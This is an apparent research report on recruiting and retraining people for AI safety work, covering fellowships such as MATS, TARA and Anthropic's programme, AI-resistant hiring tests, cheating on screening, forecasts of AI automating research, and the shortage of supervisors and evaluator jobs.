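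Anthropic's fellowship lets the company watch someone do research for four months before offering them a job, which is far more informative than an interview. That makes it a good way to hire, but it does not show that fellows would otherwise have stayed out of the field. Anthropic mentions successful fellows from physics, mathematics, computer science and cyber security, all subjects where much of the expertise carries over.

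Anthropic's announcements do not break fellows down by age or career stage, so outsiders cannot tell how well the programme served the people it was first meant for.

### TARA, a course for people who keep their jobs

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) lets people train before they decide whether to leave their jobs. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*, by its organisers Gardner-Challis and Castaing, describes the first course, which ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met from 9:30 to 5:00 every Saturday for 14 weeks and programmed in pairs, with help from a remote teaching assistant. They used the curriculum of ARENA, a five-week full-time course in the engineering skills for alignment research, and spent the last three weeks on their own projects.

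The organisers had only 46 applicants and accepted 21 of them from their written applications, without interviews. The group included full-time software engineers, academic researchers and students, so it was not purely a mid-career course. Each person paid a bond of A$150 and got A$165 back if they attended at least ten of the Saturday meetings and completed a project. Nineteen met both conditions. They put their average chance of finishing the same material alone at 42%, which suggests the weekly meetings helped.

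TARA cost only A$899 per participant. That figure excludes pay for the organisers, who volunteered or were funded by other grants, and both venues were free. Gardner-Challis and Castaing think the format would still cost five to 15 times less than a residential fellowship.

The course was also short. It took roughly 140 hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work, counting about 105 hours on Saturdays and another three and a half hours of study in a normal week. The organisers had to leave out reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), although several people had asked for it. Some participants felt held back by partners with a different level of skill, so the organisers are considering a coding test for future applicants. They also thought they had given participants too little help with the next step after the course.

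Soon after the TARA course ended, three people had part-time jobs in AI safety and one had a place on a research programme. A year later, nine of the 15 graduates TARA tracked had found a fellowship or a job in AI safety, according to *One week left* (2026), a recruitment notice. TARA did not track the other four graduates, so the share of all 19 is between 47% and 68%. The notice does not separate jobs from fellowships, which are further training.

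These results are promising for a course that accepted nearly half its applicants. Strict selection, which might explain MATS's results, cannot explain these. Motivation could, because anyone who gives up 14 Saturdays to study AI safety might well have entered the field without the course.

TARA has grown quickly since then. Kyriacos, who co-wrote the 2025 report, announced about 75 participants in six cities for the first round of 2026, and the second round was open to applicants in 12 cities from Auckland to Delhi. The organisers believe the model could train more than 1,000 people a year. They would need many more teachers who know the ARENA material, and enough openings for the graduates.

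### Should organisers approach experienced people directly?

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that fellowships do not work for established professionals. The author considers it unreasonable to ask them to leave a job and take a large pay cut for three months, with no assurance of work afterwards. Many also have to move to another city.

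How much pay mid-career people lose depends on the fellowship. The table compares stipends with the salary a person would give up, before tax. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) also offers housing, meals and travel.

| Present salary | Pay given up for MATS (10 weeks) | MATS stipend | Pay given up for Anthropic (17 weeks) | Anthropic stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | $23,000 | $11,500 | $39,000 | $65,000 |
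| $200,000 | $38,500 | $11,500 | $65,500 | $65,000 |
| $300,000 | $57,500 | $11,500 | $98,000 | $65,000 |

An engineer earning $200,000 would take no pay cut during the Anthropic fellowship. The bigger risk comes afterwards, because at least half of the fellows in a typical cohort get no offer from the company and have to look for work elsewhere. Career changers on Upskill in Cyber faced a similar risk, with less money to live on.

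The post proposes that organisers find people with outstanding records and invite them. It takes as its model an event called Praxis, whose organisers used competition results to identify the best debaters of the past decade. They sent the debaters some reading, held two days of talks and discussions with people in the field, and then helped those who were interested apply for positions. The author would like to do the same for mathematicians, physicists and communications specialists.

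Grants would then pay for the career change. BlueDot Impact and Coefficient Giving both offer transition grants, and the author values them partly because they show hesitant professionals that they are wanted in the field. But a grant only helps people who have already decided to move, so something else has to interest them first. Finally, organisers would match the new arrivals with co-founders or advisers to help them start organisations.

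One reader replied that the sacrifices involved in a fellowship may usefully filter for people who are really committed. The reader conceded that family obligations stop some people however committed they are, but thought organisers underrate such filters. The reader also doubted that anyone could tell before a workshop which guests shared the field's aims, and worried that brilliant debaters might persuade everyone to follow the wrong strategy.

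The other disagreement is about how much newcomers need to learn. The author thinks a week of reading and a weekend workshop could teach experienced people enough about AI safety. He or she would leave out the field's internal debates because motivated people can study them later. The reader answered that people pick up only a shallow version of another point of view that way, and that most need help to understand it properly.

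The author is probably right about managers and communications staff, who would do much the same work as before. A weekend workshop can persuade a physicist to change fields, but it is far too short to teach the technical work. TARA's 140 hours covered only part of an introductory curriculum, and AI Singapore gives people who can already build machine learning models at least six more months of training.

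Direct invitations have the advantage of reaching people who would never apply for training. They work best when a person's record is relevant to the work. A physicist's papers are some evidence of research ability. A debating title is evidence of skill at argument, which may help in policy work but is little evidence that someone can design an experiment.

Lost income is a flawed measure of commitment because how much people can give up also depends on their savings. A single 25-year-old can afford ten weeks on a stipend more easily than a 45-year-old with two children, even if the older person cares more about the work. TARA's bond and its 14 Saturdays also require commitment, but most people with jobs can manage both. A fellowship could reserve some places for people who have finished such a course, so that they would find out whether they enjoy the work and can do it before resigning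 from their jobs.

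## How does AI change what to test and whom to train?

Language models can now pass many of the online tests that a mass screening scheme would use, so a score from an unsupervised test is poor evidence of what an applicant can do. AI agents also do a growing share of the research that trainees would spend months learning to do. On the shortest forecasts, AI will replace the best human AI researchers before someone who starts retraining in January 2027 finishes.

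### How Claude caught up with Anthropic's engineering test

Anthropic selects its performance engineers, who make AI models run faster on their chips, partly with a take-home test. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume, who designed the test, describes how he had to keep replacing it because of successive Claude models.

In the original version of the test, candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip. They could use AI, as they would in the job. More than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024. It was especially useful for judging people with little experience on paper, which a screening scheme would also need to do. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree.

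By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the four-hour limit. Hume wrote a second version that started where Opus 4 began to struggle, and cut the limit to two hours. That version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached the pass mark in under an hour, and after two hours it matched the best score any person had achieved, which had involved heavy use of an earlier Claude.

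Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. He decided against it because a ban is hard to enforce and because engineers use AI at work. He also rejected requiring candidates to beat Claude's score. People typically spend half the two hours understanding the problem, and by then Claude is far ahead, so a candidate's best strategy might be just to watch Claude work.

Hume next tried a problem adapted from a difficult piece of his own work, but Opus 4.5 solved that too when it had longer to think. Many engineers have struggled with similar problems, so the model had many examples to learn from. He then wrote puzzles in a tiny, oddly restricted programming language. Opus 4.5 failed the one he tried it on, and his colleagues could still outperform the model. Candidates' early scores correlate well with the quality of their past work, though Hume doesn't report how they perform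 once hired. Anthropic has since released Opus 4.8, 5.0 and 5.5, and one of these may well solve the puzzles.

The redesign moved the test from a work sample towards an aptitude test. Hardly anyone has practised programming in such a strange language, so the score depends more on how quickly a person works out something new. That might suit career changers who can already program. But the original worked because it resembled the job, and Hume regrets that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have".

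### A few cheats can fill all the places

MATS caught about 6% of test-takers misusing AI on its research-taste test. Even a share that small can ruin a competitive test, because the cheats end up among the top scorers, from whom the programme picks its trainees.

Suppose 2,000 people apply for 100 places, 20% of the applicants could learn the job, and the test has a validity of 0.3. Suppose also that those who cheat outscore every honest applicant but are, on average, equally able.

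| Applicants who cheat | Places that go to cheats | Trainees who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41 |
| 2% | 40 | 34 |
| 5% | 100 | 20 |

If 5% cheat, the test is no better than drawing lots.

Supervision would prevent most of this, but it would remove the main advantage of mass screening, which is that testing one more person costs almost nothing. About 25,000 people took the free online test for the 2015 SANS academy in Britain. If supervised sessions had cost $100 per person, testing them all would have cost $2.5 million, or about $83,000 for each of the 30 trainees. Fewer people would also have taken the test. A mildly curious engineer with children might take an online test in the evening but not give up a day to travel to a test centre.

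A cheaper method is to let everyone take the test online and then retest the highest scorers under supervision. In the example with 5% cheating, retesting the top 300 at the same price per person would cost $30,000, which is little compared with the cost of training 100 people. The shortlist has to be long because 100 of the 300 would be cheats, leaving only 200 places for honest applicants.

Universities have the same problem with coursework. MIT's *Designing Programming Courses in the AI Era* calls oral exams the strongest guard against AI help but also the most expensive, and suggests using them to check some students at random. A screening scheme could similarly ask shortlisted applicants to explain their answers in a short conversation.

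MIT also describes exams that allow internet use but give students little time, on the theory that those who understand the material will work faster. Hume's experience suggests that this no longer works well for programming, since a tight time limit favours the model over the person. Human experts still beat Claude on his original test when they had unlimited time, but few applicants with jobs could spare that much time.

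A screening scheme could instead let applicants use AI and judge what they achieve with it. It would have to give everyone the same model, or the scores would partly reflect who pays for the best subscription.

### Can AI design experiments better than researchers?

A trainee's prospects depend more on how well AI does research than on how well it does on tests, because AI can do well on tests without being able to do the job. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 AI models with human experts on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The person or model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip.

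The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, and the models were compared with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, using computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, where most of the cost was pay.

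The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it would rise 16- to 64-fold while someone retrained for 12 to 18 months. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, so it would roughly double during the training. Efficiency matters most to a team short of computing and less to one stuck on a hard question, which needs better results.

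The tasks were also easier to check than most research, because a scoring program quickly showed whether an idea had helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. They did not test whether models can choose a problem worth solving. They found no truly new component in the 540 model submissions they classified or in any of the experts' submissions.

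People were still clearly better at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Checking for random variation is ordinary statistical caution, which many people learn outside AI.

AI has done worse at inventing methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to find a training technique as good as a recently published one that the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of computing.

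There is less evidence on alignment research itself. The TASTE benchmark has 92 pairs of safety research proposals, labelled with experienced researchers' preferences. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher agrees with those labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest, compared with 50% for guessing. A reader of *TASTE can AI models judge AI safety research proposals* objected that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable had used little reasoning and no web search. Both the people and the model might do better with more time, and the researchers' preferences may be wrong.

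### How much work AI companies still leave to people

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. It also found that AI is automating some parts of the research, but that people remain involved. In late November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)).

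OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents perform unevenly. They complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, and 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports OpenAI's view that people are still central to AI development.

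The order in which AI takes over tasks matters as much to newcomers as how many it takes over. For example, watching a training run for faults is a good way for beginners to learn, but agents already do most of this monitoring.

### Would a trainee finish in time?

AI Singapore's apprentices often prepare for several months and then train for another six or nine months, so a reasonable guess is that a capable programmer would need 12 to 18 months to become useful in AI safety. Someone who began in January 2027 would be ready between January and July 2028.

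In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This means roughly that an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

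The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, expects a much longer wait. Its members considered when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. (Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting world events.)

| Forecast | Date of the milestone | Time left after 12 months' training | Time left after 18 months' training |
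|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | during 2027 | none | none |
| Same group, from AI company staff's estimates of their own speed-up | mid-2028 | about 6 months | none |
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the same group, August 2026 | even odds by the end of 2028 | 12 months | 6 months |
| Median superforecaster on the panel | 2047 | about 19 years | about 18 years |
| Median expert on the panel | 2050 | about 22 years | about 21 years |

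The two groups forecast different events. AI could replace AI researchers long before it surpasses professionals in every other office job, so the panel's dates do not directly contradict the earlier ones.

The short forecast depends heavily on one source, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The forecast could also move back, since it has moved so far in three months. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo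 and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had barely changed.

The panel's record is a reason to discount its dates too. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most, and experts had also been too cautious. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Others fall between the extremes. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, which would leave a trainee about two years.

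### The case that retraining comes too late

Suppose a funder gives a 60% chance to the short forecast, in which AI replaces people before they finish the training, and a 40% chance to a long one, in which each person who completes it works in the field for five years. The funder should then expect an average of two years of work per person, so each year of work costs two and a half times as much as it would under the long forecast alone. Helping an experienced security tester start evaluating AI within three months is a safer investment, because it buys some work even if the short forecast is right.

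However, Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown in AI development, and they call for one. A slowdown would give trainees time to finish and would probably increase demand for them, since someone would have to judge when development could safely resume. Retraining is therefore partly insurance against having too few people to test AI if governments or companies slow it down.

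### The case that checking becomes the scarce skill

AI tools might also make the training shorter. TasteVal's experts directed their experiments without writing any code. Trainees could do the same, and practice designing experiments and interpreting results instead of spending months practicing programming. Nobody seems to have tested whether this produces competent evaluators sooner, and people may struggle to find mistakes in code they could not have written.

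In software, the bottleneck has already moved from writing code to reviewing it, according to *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026). Hume describes a similar change at Anthropic, where performance engineers now spend their time on difficult debugging, system design and ways to verify that their systems work correctly. If AI safety changes in the same way, a scheme should look for people who are good at noticing wrong results. Statisticians, auditors and security testers are obvious candidates, although there is no direct evidence that they would do better than other able people.

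In a selection test, applicants could look for planted mistakes in a realistic research report and propose a further experiment. One mistake might be to credit a new safeguard with raising the share of harmful requests a model refuses from 90% to 91.5%, when identical runs differ by two points. The test would need to be supervised, since a language model could probably find many of the mistakes.

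Hume warns that debugging and verification are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared knowledge of the system. So the skills that AI makes more valuable may be the hardest to find with a short, cheap test. People have also usually learned to check work by first doing a lot of it themselves, which will be harder if employers hire fewer juniors.

Trainees are more likely to do useful work soon in evaluation than in alignment research, where someone must first choose a question worth answering. Because the forecasts differ so widely, a scheme would do best to begin with a few weeks of part-time training in checking AI-run experiments, followed by a paid trial on a real evaluation. Trainees could then start contributing within months, and the organisers could decide whether to offer longer courses once they know more about how fast AI is improving.

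## Who would supervise and employ the people trained?

Managers at AI safety organisations say experienced supervisors are harder to find than money. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are due to finish research fellowships in 2026, which is probably several times as many as the field's known employers will hire.

### Why employers want people who need little supervision

In late 2025 MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them in technical AI safety. The interviewees described a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring suffers, so an organisation may have money for more staff and still be unable to take them on.

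Because supervision is scarce, employers hold out for people who can work independently from the start. A bad hire would take up supervisors' time, so employers rely heavily on references from people who have worked with the candidate and whose judgement they know. They give these references more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references matter little to them, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

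This is a problem for anyone recruited through a test, such as an accountant with a top score but no colleague in the field to vouch for her. A fellowship can give her one, but some employers found that even three months was too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently or only did well under close supervision. Others preferred four-week work trials used only for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. MATS also suggests that mentors write a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence for other employers.

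A few large organisations had the opposite problem. They had capacity for more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring.

BlueDot asked hiring managers at more than ten organisations what they needed, and they gave similar answers. They want people who can lead work independently and who care about AI risk. They accept experience from other fields, and would consider, for example, an engineer who has built complex systems at a demanding company and can help a junior colleague who is stuck.

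Both organisations stand to benefit from their own conclusions. MATS trains fellows and depends on donations, and concludes that fellowships are a crucial route into jobs. BlueDot concludes that capable people mainly lack knowledge of the field, which its own course teaches. MATS also describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, with few interviews about governance. The two accounts support each other to some extent, though they may draw on some of the same employers.

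### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

MATS divides the people whom technical organisations want into three types:

- Iterators run experiments quickly and develop ideas within an existing line of research.
- Connectors start new lines of research.
- Amplifiers help other people's research along by managing projects and putting the results to use.

In the experiment with the owl-loving model, a connector might have suspected that numbers could carry a preference from one model to another. An iterator would have tried one filter after another to stop the transfer. An amplifier would have kept the project on schedule and explained the result to policymakers.

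Employers want iterators most, but they expect this to change as AI does more of the routine experimentation. Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. Employers also expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They already find that senior engineers get more out of AI tools, because senior engineers notice and correct the AI's badly designed programs. Juniors often accept the code as it is, and somebody has to rewrite it later.

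If employers are right, a course that mainly teaches people to run experiments would prepare them for the jobs likely to disappear first. But it is unclear how accurate such forecasts have been. A reader who asked how well MATS's 2024 report on hiring needs had held up was told that MATS had not formally checked. Even if the field needs more connectors, there may be few vacancies for them, because most organisations have one founder who sets the direction and a staff who follow it. Additional connectors may therefore have to start their own organisations.

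### More fellows than openings

By a rough estimate, fellows far outnumber the jobs available to them. Suppose the technical organisations on McAleese's list had 750 staff in autumn 2026 and keep growing by 21 to 26% a year. They would create about 160 to 200 new jobs over the next year. If 10 to 15% of their staff also leave and are replaced, there would be roughly 230 to 310 openings, or one for every six to 11 fellows trained in 2026. If the list misses half the workforce, there would be one opening for every three to five fellows.

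The competition is less severe than this suggests because many fellows are not looking for a full-time job. SPAR, a remote programme that people can do part-time, took about 300 participants in one recent round. The total also counts some people more than once. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay found that over 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship, and nearly a third did at ERA and Talos. Some may have planned this, but others probably took a second fellowship because they could not find a job.

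The most selective programmes still place most of their fellows. Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, runs a six-month fellowship called Astra. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports that over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, some at METR and at the British and American government institutes that test AI. If every programme did as well, 1,600 to 2,000 people would enter the field from the 2026 fellowships alone, more than twice the technical staff on McAleese's list. The field has never grown nearly that fast, so the organisers of a much larger training scheme should not expect to match Astra's placement rate.

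Fellowships are still expanding. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, which would mean about 360 fellows a year at its recent cohort size. Yet many fellowships leave places unfilled because their organisers, like the employers, seem to prefer that to accepting someone they have doubts about.

### Why MATS turns would-be mentors away

MATS rejects most of the people who offer to mentor, which is odd if supervisors are so scarce. It accepted everyone who offered in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026.

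For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors. Together they wanted about 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have 80. Twelve advisers from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and funders rated the applicants out of ten. MATS accepted those who averaged at least 7. It also accepted some who scored between 5 and 7, partly to keep a range of research areas.

MATS chose these cutoffs partly to fit the number of fellows it could take. A rejected mentor may therefore have been perfectly competent. The advisers' standards mattered too, but the immediate limit that winter was the number of places for fellows, and mentors would have taken 143 more people than MATS had room for. (Some of those requests came from mentors who were accepted but got fewer fellows than they wanted.)

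Mentoring a fellow also takes much less commitment than employing one. MATS pays the fellow, its own research managers help with supervision, and the arrangement ends after about ten weeks. A researcher who would mentor three fellows on those terms may not have time to train three permanent employees. Employers can therefore be short of supervisors even when many people are willing to mentor for a few months.

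A retraining scheme could start with the mentors MATS turned down. Someone the advisers rated 6 for leading original research might be good enough to supervise a standard evaluation. The scheme could test this by assigning trainees at random to mentors above and below MATS's cutoff, then having an outsider assess the trainees' work without knowing who supervised it.

### How many jobs are there for evaluators?

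The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the total lower, at roughly 100 employees. Some employees came from the intelligence agencies, so the institute hires people who built their careers elsewhere.

The AI Security Institute had few openings for beginners in October 2026. Its *Current openings* page listed eight entries, four of which only invited expressions of interest. At least three of the other four were for senior people: an engineering lead, a senior software engineer for chemical and biological risks, and the leader of a research workstream. In August the institute had also advertised for a manager (*Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, 2026).

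One day's vacancies are a poor measure of a year's hiring, so this estimate starts from staff size. Suppose an evaluation organisation grows by 20% a year, replaces another 15% of its staff, and gives a third of the openings to beginners. With 100 technical staff, the British institute would hire 35 people a year, about 12 of them beginners. METR, with 35 staff, would hire about 12 people, including four beginners. Together they would have about 16 openings a year for beginners, and newly retrained evaluators would compete for them with fellows from Astra and MATS.

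Other governments would add to this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar organisations in ten other countries in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They also say the British institute attracts excellent technical staff despite paying less than private companies. Most of its offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, so a government evaluator can apparently recruit without matching METR's top salary.

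The institute's work depends on AI companies' cooperation, because it has no legal power to make them share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think its access to models before release is already under threat. If it lost that access, it would have less to test and so less reason to hire.

Laws that require testing would make demand more reliable. Suppose the Massachusetts bill that Irwin describes, with its three or so evaluations a year, applied to ten companies:

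| Size of each evaluation | Evaluations a year | Full-time evaluators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 people for 2 months | 30 | 30 |
| 12 people for 3 months | 30 | 90 |

One such law could therefore create work for roughly one to two and a half times METR's present staff. That would be a big change for independent evaluators, who might have to find these people within about a year, but the number of jobs would still be small compared with the number of fellows finishing programmes. If several jurisdictions accepted the same evaluation, a second law would add much less work than the first.

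### Does evaluation need less supervision than research?

Some evaluation work is easy to supervise because the results can be checked quickly, which is rarely true of alignment projects. The Star reports that the British institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. A supervisor with some knowledge of security could quickly tell from the chatbot's answers whether the attack had worked.

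A team that finds nothing is harder to supervise, because the model's safeguards may be strong or the testers may not have been good enough to break them. Telling the difference takes someone who has broken into many such systems. Governments and companies would rely on a negative result when deciding whether a model is safe to release, so a team of beginners would still need an experienced person to approve its conclusions.

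A beginner could work under lighter supervision on narrower evaluation tasks, such as writing test questions, repeating a known attack on a new model or looking for bugs in a scoring script. In MATS's winter 2024–25 cohort, the typical fellow shared a mentor with two others. If supervising these tasks took half as much time as supervising research, the same mentor could supervise six people. That ratio is a guess, though, and the British institute's preference for senior applicants suggests that evaluators are short of supervisors too.

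### Managers and operations staff

AI safety organisations also need people to run projects, manage researchers, recruit staff and handle money. Only about seven fellowships train people for this work, with around 300 places in 2026. Employers often get dozens of qualified applicants for a research job but only zero to five for these other jobs, even when hundreds apply.

Employers filling generalist roles in AI safety usually consider people qualified only if they are good at the job, are committed to reducing the risks of AI and already know the field. Someone who has managed large projects for 20 years may not know the field. According to *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, several people interviewed about hiring thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most of these roles within weeks. Professional judgement and outside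 contacts, by contrast, take years to acquire.

One reader was surprised to hear of a shortage, because the career bootcamp they run attracts many experienced professionals interested in AI safety. Other evidence suggests that employers overlook suitable people. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job, and another regularly found at least 20 applicants per round who looked qualified. However, some applicants with impressive CVs did badly on an employer's trial task.

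Slow hiring makes the problem worse. One experienced candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. A possible model is the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship, which gave graduates of any subject one national test of writing, analysis and communication. Any federal agency could then hire those who passed, and the people hired had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. AI safety employers could share a test in the same way, although they have far fewer jobs to offer.

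Research managers could also relieve the shortage of supervisors. They can plan a project, hold weekly progress meetings and deal with personal difficulties without being outstanding researchers. If this saved a senior researcher five hours a week, the researcher could use that time to supervise the scientific work of another junior or two. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, was recruiting research managers in 2026. Some employers consider research experience essential for these managers, while others think a good manager can learn what they need in weeks.

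Funders are short of staff as well. Roughly 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, and together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They leave some promising projects unfunded because they have no time to assess them, so training a few more grantmakers could lead to more research jobs. Grantmakers need to know the field well enough to spot a bad proposal, so grantmaking is a less obvious second career than operations for someone new to AI safety.

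Management may therefore be a better way into AI safety than research for many mid-career adults, and a screening scheme that tested only for research aptitude would miss them.

### What would show whether people or jobs are scarcer?

Employers could help settle the question by publishing how long they take to fill each vacancy and how often they give up without hiring anyone. They would need to report junior and senior jobs separately, because a shortage of supervisors affects the two differently.

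| What employers and fellowships could measure | If able beginners are scarce | If supervisors are scarce | If money for salaries is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior vacancies | Open for months | Rarely advertised | Rarely advertised |
| Senior vacancies | No clear pattern | Open for months | Rarely advertised |
| Searches that end without a hire | Common for junior jobs | Common for senior jobs | Rare |
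| Strong fellows still looking after six months | Few | Many | Many |

Employers' accounts fit the third column best. Employers say they have money to spend but few people to supervise newcomers, and little interest in beginners who need help. The British institute's vacancies also fit that column, though they are a small sample.

A job can also stay open for months because the employer is slow or wants a perfect candidate. After a failed search, the employer should record whether the best candidate it rejected could have done the job with six months of support. If most of these candidates could have, the field has the people but lacks the capacity to train them. If most could not, better screening and training would help directly.

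Application numbers are less informative, even when they rise sharply. AI risk got a great deal of public attention in September 2026, which may have led more people to apply to fellowships. Anthropic took applications for its January cohort until 18 October, so its figures should be among the first to show any effect. It would be more useful to know how many new applicants have enough experience to supervise others. Another thousand applications from students would mostly increase competition for the same mentors.

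## How far could screening and retraining enlarge the pool, and how fast?

Under middling assumptions, a scheme that tested 10,000 working adults a year would add about 20 AI evaluators and two alignment researchers a year. The total would be just over 100 under favourable assumptions and about one under unfavourable ones. The scheme would add so few alignment researchers because hardly anyone who takes the test could learn the work. In evaluation, it would find more capable people than employers had posts and supervisors for.

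### How many people could take the test?

The supply of people to test is very large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 1.7 million software developers, 180,000 information security analysts and more than 200,000 data scientists in the United States alone. Testing 10,000 of them would reach about one in 200. Finding that many volunteers looks feasible, since Upskill in Cyber attracted nearly 1,900 applicants in four weeks and 25,000 people took the free SANS test in 2015.

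Existing fellowships have also assessed and turned away many people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) finds that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and suggests sending near misses straight to another programme's second round or adding them to a shared database. MATS alone rejected about 2,000 people for summer 2026. Recruiting from these applicants would save most of the cost of testing, but they already want to work in AI safety and many will enter the field without help, so a scheme to enlarge the field has more to gain from people who have never applied.

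### Finding the few who could do alignment research

Nobody has measured what share of people could learn alignment research, but suppose for illustration that 2% of those tested could. That would be 200 people out of 10,000. If the scheme accepted the top 5% on a test with a validity of 0.3, Taylor and Russell's method gives a success rate of 6.8%, so 34 of the 500 trainees could succeed. At $100,000 per trainee, training would cost $50 million, or about $1.5 million per success.

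Using the test only to decide who is assessed further costs much less. In the example below, the top 1,000 scorers spend a supervised day on a work sample and a structured interview, which together have a validity of 0.4. The best 100 then do a four-week paid trial with a validity of 0.6, and 20 of them get full training. All three validities are assumptions, and the last two apply only to the people who reach those stages. The calculation also assumes that ability within each selected group follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true.

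| Stage | People | Could learn alignment research | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online test | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| Supervised work sample and interview | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |
| Four-week paid trial | 100 | 17 | 17% |
| Full training | 20 | 9 | 44% |

After the test and the work sample, the success rate is 17%, which is still too low to justify a year of training for everyone left. The paid trial raises it to 44%. If the scheme had instead trained the 20 people who scored highest on the online test, only two or three would have succeeded.

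Selection costs $1.4 million if each test costs $10, each supervised day $300 and each trial $10,000. Training 20 people adds $2 million, so each success costs about $380,000, a quarter of the cost when selecting with a single test. But this process still rejects 191 of the 200 people who could have learned the work.

MATS's experience also supports using easily obtained scores to rule people out. In the last stage of the 2026 selection, mentors ranked almost none of the applicants with the lowest composite scores, and the analyst suggested a firm minimum at the 30th to 40th percentile. The scores were much less useful for telling good applicants from very good ones.

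The problem is milder for AI evaluation. If 20% of the people tested could learn it, the same test alone would give a success rate of 41%, and a day of supervised work samples would raise that rate. A separate month of paid trials is probably unnecessary, because the trial can be part of the training.

### A model of supply and capacity

The number of people a scheme adds each year is the smaller of two quantities:

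- **Supply** = people tested × share admitted to training × share who reach an employer's standard × share hired × share who would not have entered anyway
- **Capacity** = supervisors × extra trainees each can take + posts that need little supervision

Capacity here means room for people who would not otherwise have entered the field. Everyone else would have taken up a supervisor's time anyway, so they don't need new places.

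The share of trainees who would not have entered the field anyway affects the estimate more than any other input that is hard to observe. The best evidence from AI safety comes from Holton and Yagudin, whom AI Safety Camp commissioned to assess its short team research projects. They traced 101 participants and found 21 who first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. Thirteen of these already had research experience in AI or a related field. The other eight, or 38% of the 21, had plausibly changed career because of the camp. That judgement is subjective, and Yagudin is a former participant.

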